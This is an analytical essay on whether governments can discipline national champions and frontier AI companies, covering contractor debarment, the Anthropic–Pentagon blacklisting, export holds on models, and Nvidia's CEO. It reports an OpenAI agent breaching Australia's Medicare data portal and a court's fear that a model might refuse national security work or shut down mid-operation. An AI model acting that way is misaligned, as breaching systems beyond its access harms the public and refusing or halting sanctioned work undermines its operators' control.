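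Several investors and former directors wanted Intel to separate its factories from its chip design business. The government's option to buy more shares, shown in the last row of the table, makes that split more expensive, whereas the Justice Department pushed AT&T to break up. Intel also warned investors that the government's stake could hurt its business abroad, where it earns about three quarters of its revenue.

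When Intel was accused of breaking the law, its home government treated it more leniently than European regulators did. The European Commission fined it €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving computer makers discounts to keep them from buying a rival's chips, though the courts later cancelled most of the fine. The American authorities settled a similar case in 2010 by limiting Intel's conduct, without fining it.

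### Who gets shut out of government contracts

Exclusion from federal contracts should be the penalty contractors fear most. Debarment makes a company ineligible for new contracts for a fixed period, while suspension does so until an investigation or court case ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. The agency decides whether to exclude a company, and is meant to do so to protect itself from an unreliable supplier rather than to punish.

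Most of the firms that federal agencies exclude from contracts are small. GAO (1987) found that of 112 firms the Pentagon suspended over three years, 40 were small and another 67 probably were. Amey, a lawyer at the watchdog group POGO, pointed out in a critical article, *Suspension and debarment*, that none of the 43,000 people and businesses then excluded was a large contractor. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), who both used to make these decisions for federal agencies, found the same imbalance in *Suspension And Debarment*, along with a "shockingly low" number of exclusions.

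These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because there are far more small contractors than large ones. If there are 100 large contractors and each has a 1 per cent chance of being excluded at any given time, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is on the list. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being excluded, the chance of finding none on the list would be below 1 per cent. Amey's figure therefore rules out frequent exclusion of large contractors, but it can't show that they are treated differently from small ones that do the same things.

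Large companies can also avoid exclusion for legitimate reasons. Robbins and Nguyen write that agencies now often contact a company before excluding it, and the company then improves its compliance to avoid the penalty. A large firm can dismiss the guilty managers and hire monitors, but in a firm of ten people the guilty manager may be the owner. Even when agencies exclude large contractors, *Principled or Practical Responsibility* (Warnock, 2021) notes that the exclusion is brief and agencies often waive it. In fiscal 2004, for example, the Air Force and the Army both cited compelling reasons to keep buying from excluded suppliers, according to the GAO.

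The best statistical evidence comes from *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999), which studied companies after press reports that the government was investigating, indicting or suspending them for defrauding the military. Companies outside the top 100 defence contractors lost market value and later government business, while those in the top 100 lost almost none of either. The top 100's shares still fell less after controlling for company size, type of fraud and previous offences. The study measured financial losses rather than exclusion itself, but exclusion matters because of the business a company loses.

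Agencies that cannot do without a supplier can still respond to fraud quietly, by making it harder for that supplier to overcharge. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) looked at companies that whistleblowers had accused of cheating the government. Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with these companies, but they did replace about 14 per cent of the contracts that reimburse a company's costs, which are hard to monitor, with fixed-price ones.

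Large companies have sometimes wrongly believed they were too important to exclude from federal contracts, as the legal site JD Supra warns. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents while competing with Lockheed to launch military satellites. The suspension lasted 20 months, and the Air Force moved about $1 billion in launches to Lockheed. Federal agencies also excluded the telephone company MCI for about five months after an accounting fraud, and BP for 16 months after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In each case the government had another supplier. The Air Force could punish Boeing's rocket business because Lockheed's rockets could carry the same satellites, but no other American company could have built the 737 MAX.

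### Champions, or any large employer?

The companies that broke the law had very different offences and governments, but their penalties look much alike.

| | Money | Prison | Break-up | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | $24.8m in 1995 | One former executive | No | No |
| BAE | $400m in America, £30m in Britain | No | No | No |
| Boeing (737 MAX) | $487m in fines, about $3.6bn in all | No | No | No |
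| Airbus | €3.6bn | No top executive | No | No |
| Samsung | Small beside its profits | Its leader, for 18 months | No | No |

Fines are also the usual penalty in much larger samples. Of more than 2,100 resolved cases in POGO's database of misconduct by federal contractors, about 7 per cent were criminal prosecutions, and about 2 per cent led to an employee being jailed. Companies paid $13.5 billion in 511 cases of fraud against the Pentagon between 1995 and 2018, an average of $26 million per case. Larger fines had little or no measurable effect on whether fraud happened again.

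Governments may treat any large employer this way, so none of this shows that champion status protects a company. *The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2019) found that large employers are less likely to face action from the SEC. An earlier summary of the work, *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015), explains that the result held after controlling for firm size, accounting quality and political donations. Enforcement also varied with how much the government had to care about voters. This pattern is what one would expect if officials were protecting jobs, which they could do without foreign competition or a national goal.

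American prosecutors learned to worry about jobs in 2002, when they convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. After the collapse, prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements far more often. A company didn't have to be an American champion to get one, since in 2012 prosecutors gave one to HSBC, a British bank that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money.

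South Korea's president pardoned Samsung's Lee for the sake of the economy, and on the same day he pardoned Shin Dong-bin, the chairman of Lotte, who had been convicted of bribery in the same scandal. Lotte is best known for department stores, hotels and sweets. Since its chairman was pardoned too, Samsung's place in the world chip industry was probably not essential to Lee's pardon, although it made the pardon easier to defend.

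Size doesn't fully explain the leniency either, because Karpoff and colleagues controlled for it and still found that leading defence contractors were punished lightly. Their result suggests that dependence matters, since a top-100 contractor sells the Pentagon a great deal whether or not anyone sees its success as a national goal. There is decent evidence, then, that governments go easier on companies that employ many voters or supply things they need. The evidence that they go easier on a champion because it is a champion is much weaker. It consists mainly of the BAE case, in which a foreign government made the threat, and the tendency of American prosecutors to be harder on foreign firms. A good test would compare champions with other companies that have as many employees and sell the government as much.

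The choice of cases makes the leniency look more common than it is. Champions might break the law 100 times and receive unusual leniency in 10 of those cases. If newspapers and historians write about nine of the lenient cases but only nine of the other 90, a reader will conclude that governments spare champions half the time. The BAE inquiry is famous because the government stopped it, while few people remember a contractor that paid an ordinary fine. There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody can write about bribes that a friendly government never looked for.

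Break-ups and prison sentences are rare for companies of every kind, so their rarity among champions is weak evidence of favour. The United States has broken up hardly any large companies since AT&T. POGO's figures are also weak evidence, because they leave out small contractors, whose prosecution rate would show whether 7 per cent is low. Exclusion from contracts is stronger evidence, because agencies regularly exclude small firms but have excluded large ones only when they could buy elsewhere.

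## Whether governments can still discipline AI companies

Federal agencies have excluded large contractors only when they could buy elsewhere. Some people expect AI companies to leave governments with nowhere else to buy, and so to escape discipline. The argument has four steps:

1. The state comes to rely on one company's models.
2. No other company has a substitute ready.
3. Punishing the company would therefore hurt the state, or help China.
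4. Officials' threats stop being credible, and the company can ignore them.

The last step doesn't quite follow, because other companies would see the punishment. Suppose that replacing a company's model would cost agencies $1.5 billion in disruption, and that its obedience in some dispute is worth $500 million to them. If it were the only AI company, officials would do better to back down, and the company would know that. But suppose four rivals also supply the government, and seeing the punishment makes each of them obey in a similar dispute. Punishment then brings in $2 billion, more than it costs, even if the punished company never gives way. A government is therefore in a much weaker position if it depends on one indispensable company than if it can choose among five good ones.

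*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, gives another reason to think punishment would hurt the state. Officials can force a laboratory to hand over a model, but competitors will have better ones within a few months. Staying at the frontier depends on particular researchers, many of them already rich, who can leave for a competitor whenever they like. In the essay's imagined case, government pressure drives out senior staff, investors get scared, and the laboratory can't pay for its computing power. The government guarantees its debts, takes seats on the board and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The essay assumes that a determined government will get its way, so it addresses the consequences of coercion rather than whether governments are capable of it.

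### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch it off, so only the contract enforced these limits. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

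In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

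The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Government lawyers also feared that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The legal site Lawfare agreed that Claude raised genuine worries about reliability, but found serious legal problems with the government's response.

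### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to serve. The second threat conflicted with the first, because it treated Anthropic as too important to lose rather than too dangerous to use. It also suggests that Hegseth was not sure his other suppliers could replace Anthropic.

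Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth then forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of the two laws he used defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Officials had typically used the label for opponents such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

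The ban showed how quickly different parts of the government could stop using Claude. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the drug regulator. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to stop using Claude.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced its cyber model, Mythos. Ten days later, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it. Agencies could replace Claude for office work in days, but officials apparently saw nothing as good as Mythos for finding weaknesses in software.

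### OpenAI's replacement contract

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Pentagon contract on the day of the ban. The contract lets the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, so it could check whether anyone crossed these lines.

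The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof of this. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* also notes that the limit on weapons covers only cases where law or policy requires human control, so a change of policy could loosen it. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the contract so that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI had also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

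If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which could not interfere with its model, with OpenAI, which runs software to watch for forbidden uses. That is an odd choice for a department that said it was worried about interference. The Pentagon can answer that OpenAI accepted the principle it cared about, that the law sets the limits. But in that case its dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the model may be used, and the Pentagon didn't need to argue that Anthropic might sabotage it.

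### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | 2010 procurement law | 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful retaliation | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |
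| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the sanctions. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left them arguing that they could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from anyone it liked.

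The appeals court deferred much more to officials. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). His opinion also raised the possibility that a model could shut down during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

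Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. That is only modest evidence without a count of the similar rulings the court left in place.

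If the Pentagon had simply ended its contract, there would be little to object to, because a customer who stops buying is neither disciplining nor coercing anyone. But the contractor boycott was coercion, since no law authorised it and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The designation that survived in Washington is harder to classify. It rests on a general law, but Hegseth had threatened to use it as a penalty before anyone had assessed the risk.

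The threat was credible, since officials carried it out within three days. It still failed, because Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business instead. Unlike the laboratory jhallard imagined, the company did not collapse. It announced Mythos within six weeks of the ban, and in June its valuation was $965 billion. But Lin had suspended the widest sanctions in March, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. The company had told the court that those sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

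### Two releases held up in June

In June, Anthropic had to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under a Commerce Department order against foreign users. The department lifted the order late that month, after weeks of talks led the company to add cybersecurity safeguards, according to Smillie.

Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners while the government tested them. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after saying it had received the go-ahead. Altman did not object to such testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly.

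These two episodes are the best evidence against the third step of the argument. Any fear that a short delay would help China did not stop the administration from holding up the newest models of two leading American companies within weeks of each other.

These two cases also look more like discipline than the blacklisting does. The pressure had a plausible safety purpose, ended when the companies made changes, and also applied to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House. But Anthropic apparently learned what the Commerce Department wanted through negotiation rather than from a standard it could have read beforehand, and OpenAI "agreed" to a limited release just after seeing what happened to a competitor without an agreement. Neither company had a hearing before an independent judge, and a third developer could not have worked out from either case what standard its own model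 would have to meet. The government was still coercing the companies, though in a mild and possibly useful way.

### The Medicare breach

Also in June, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through other software) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November his government was planning tougher rules.

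This would count as discipline if it led to a general law or a penalty under an existing one. In the meantime, the power to investigate failed. A regulator can't examine an accident it doesn't know about, and three months is long enough for a developer to replace the model involved.

Unlike the United States, Australia has no frontier AI company to protect. Foreign prosecutors have often acted when a company's own government would not, as American prosecutors did after Britain dropped its inquiry into BAE. But Australia can't order OpenAI to stop a release in California. It can fine the company, shut it out of public contracts or restrict its products in Australia. If it wants models of the same quality from another company, it will have to buy those abroad too.

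### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of two extramarital affairs. American intelligence suspected one of the women, a former executive of the company Megaspeed, of spying for China, which Beijing denied. The other relationship was with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*.

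On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO after President Trump pressed the board to take him back. Officials said Trump was worried about the economy. His administration spent the preceding weekend planning the return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Inquiries into Nvidia chips reaching China were still going on when Huang was reinstated.

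Officials were protecting Huang here, much as South Korea's presidents protected Samsung's heir for the sake of the economy. Whether they were also protecting Nvidia from the law depends on what their assurances covered. If they promised only that the president would stand by Huang, that was a favour. Any promise about the chip inquiries would be far more serious, because every exporter would learn that a company can become too important to investigate. It is mildly reassuring that the inquiries are continuing, but their outcome matters more.

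The economic worry was reasonable on the morning Huang left, when Nvidia's shares fell by more than 12 per cent and the company looked set to lose about $500 billion in value, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported that the shares were down only about 4 per cent by around midday. Investors seem to have decided within hours that Nvidia could manage without him. There is much better evidence that the country depends on Nvidia's chips than that it depended on Huang.

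| What happened in 2026 | Kind of action | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon stops buying Claude | Ordinary purchasing | Replace |
| Government-wide ban and contractor boycott | Coercion | Punish |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coercion with a safety purpose | Punish |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Mild coercion with a safety purpose | Investigate |
| Medicare breach | Discipline, if Australia follows through | None yet |
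| Huang's return | Protection | Closest to restructure, since it changed who ran the company |

### Strong state or favouritism

These events can be read as evidence that the state is still stronger than any AI company. In nine months the American government barred one company from military work, made it turn off two models, held back another company's release and helped decide who runs the world's leading designer of AI chips. Nobody in the industry could stop it without going to court. Companies thought to have power over the government changed their products to get permission to sell them.

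Officials may instead have acted more on favour than on law. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in the post that banned the company, while Huang, who often appeared at his side, got his job back. Trump had demanded in 2025 that Intel's chief executive resign, and in 2026 he wanted Nvidia's to return. No legal rule supported either demand. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but Lin's findings on retaliation give it some support.

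Favour only partly explains how the administration treated AI companies. It lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within weeks and kept talking to the company about Mythos, despite what the president had said about Anthropic. It also delayed OpenAI, even though it favoured the company.

Both readings are probably right. Washington showed in 2026 that it could hurt an AI company badly, but not that it could hold one to a rule written in advance, because in most of these cases there was no such rule. The fourth step of the argument, that threats stop being credible, was plainly wrong about this year. But companies watching these events have learned to stay on good terms with officials, as Alibaba did after 2020, and have learned little about what the law requires of them. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

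This evidence comes from one administration and an industry with several leaders, so it is a much weaker guide to a future in which one laboratory is far ahead. The closest precedent is the spring of 2026, when agencies began using Mythos within weeks of a presidential order never to do business with its maker again.

### How AI compares with older champions

| | AT&T before 1982 | Boeing's airliners | Frontier AI companies |
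|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | None for most local calls | None made at home | Days for office work, months for military systems, perhaps none for the best cyber model |
| Rivals | MCI, in long distance | Airbus | About five at home, with Chinese models some months behind |
| Life of the product | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Can the state judge it? | Poorly: the regulator relied on the company | Partly: Boeing's staff did much of the certifying | Poorly, with a small testing centre |

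The main reason to think governments can still discipline frontier AI companies is that these companies are easier to replace than most older national champions. A government could not have found another telephone network in six months, but a rival AI company may offer a newer model that is better than the one being replaced.

Rapid model releases make the courts less useful. The second case against AT&T took just over seven years from filing to settlement, and a company that releases four models a year would release about 28 in that time. Anthropic's two cases moved faster but still took more than five months to reach their main rulings. By then the government had wanted a new model, restricted its successor and released it again. A judge can rule in time on a dispute about how officials treat a company, but an order about one model may arrive after everyone has stopped using it. Rapid releases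 also weaken coercion because, as jhallard argues, even the best model a government seizes will soon be outdated.

Breaking up an AI company would also be harder than dividing up AT&T's telephone exchanges, because AI researchers can quit, and a laboratory that loses a few of them may lose its place at the frontier. But governments have less need for a break-up because five companies already compete.

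Officials can easily tell whether a telephone call goes through, but an AI model might behave well in every test and still refuse an order later. The Washington judges accepted this risk as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Lin replied in effect that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why the tests were inadequate. Better testing would protect both the government and the companies, because officials could judge the product without considering the supplier's opinions. When tests are poor, officials have to rely on trust, and an official who distrusts a company's politics can call that a security risk.

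### Remedies and what they cost

A government that buys from several suppliers can punish one and keep working. Suppose keeping a second model ready costs $50 million a year and shortens a forced switch from six months to one. If six months of disruption would cost $1 billion, the backup saves about $830 million each time the government has to switch. It pays for itself if the chance of a forced switch is above about 6 per cent a year, a threshold that doesn't look high after 2026. The backup has to be in place before a dispute starts, because clearing a supplier for secret work can take 18 months, as it did for Anthropic.

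But having several suppliers also makes it easier for the government to coerce any one of them. Hegseth could blacklist Anthropic and still have other suppliers because OpenAI and xAI had accepted his terms. Buying from more companies gives officials more power but doesn't make them use it any better, so it needs to come with limits on what they can demand.

Governments can set those limits partly by attaching conditions to their support. Before signing a contract with any company or giving it federal land for a data centre, a government could require it to report serious accidents within days and let outside testers examine its models. The government would then not have to improvise a threat later. Such a reporting duty would have addressed the three months of silence over the Medicare portal if Australia had attached one to something OpenAI wanted.

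Conditions on government support are weakened by the government's ability to give them up. In 2025 the US government exchanged most of its power over Intel's grant for shares in the company. Frontier AI companies also receive little public money, so governments would have to attach conditions to contracts, permits and export licences, which matter more to some companies than to others. Conditions can also be bad. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether "all lawful uses", a condition written into contracts, was reasonable. Conditions are safest when they are public, apply to every supplier and relate to the support.

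Independent enforcers have the best record of any remedy. A prosecutor and a judge broke up AT&T over the Pentagon's objections, and in 2026 a district judge blocked the boycott of Anthropic while the president was still angry with the company. These enforcers are useful because they neither buy the company's product nor need its goodwill.

Courts are also slow, and they often defer to officials on national security, as the Washington court did. If a model is dangerous, waiting for a hearing could be reckless. A sensible compromise would let officials suspend a model at once but make the order lapse after a week or two unless a judge extended it. The government would lose some secrecy, because it would have to show the judge its evidence, and the company would lose up to two weeks of sales if the evidence turned out to be bad.

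State attorneys general are also independent enforcers, since they don't answer to the president and seldom depend on a frontier model for anything important. A federal law that overrides state AI laws takes away some of their power. Companies would benefit from having one set of rules instead of fifty, but enforcement would then depend on one administration's willingness to act against companies it likes.
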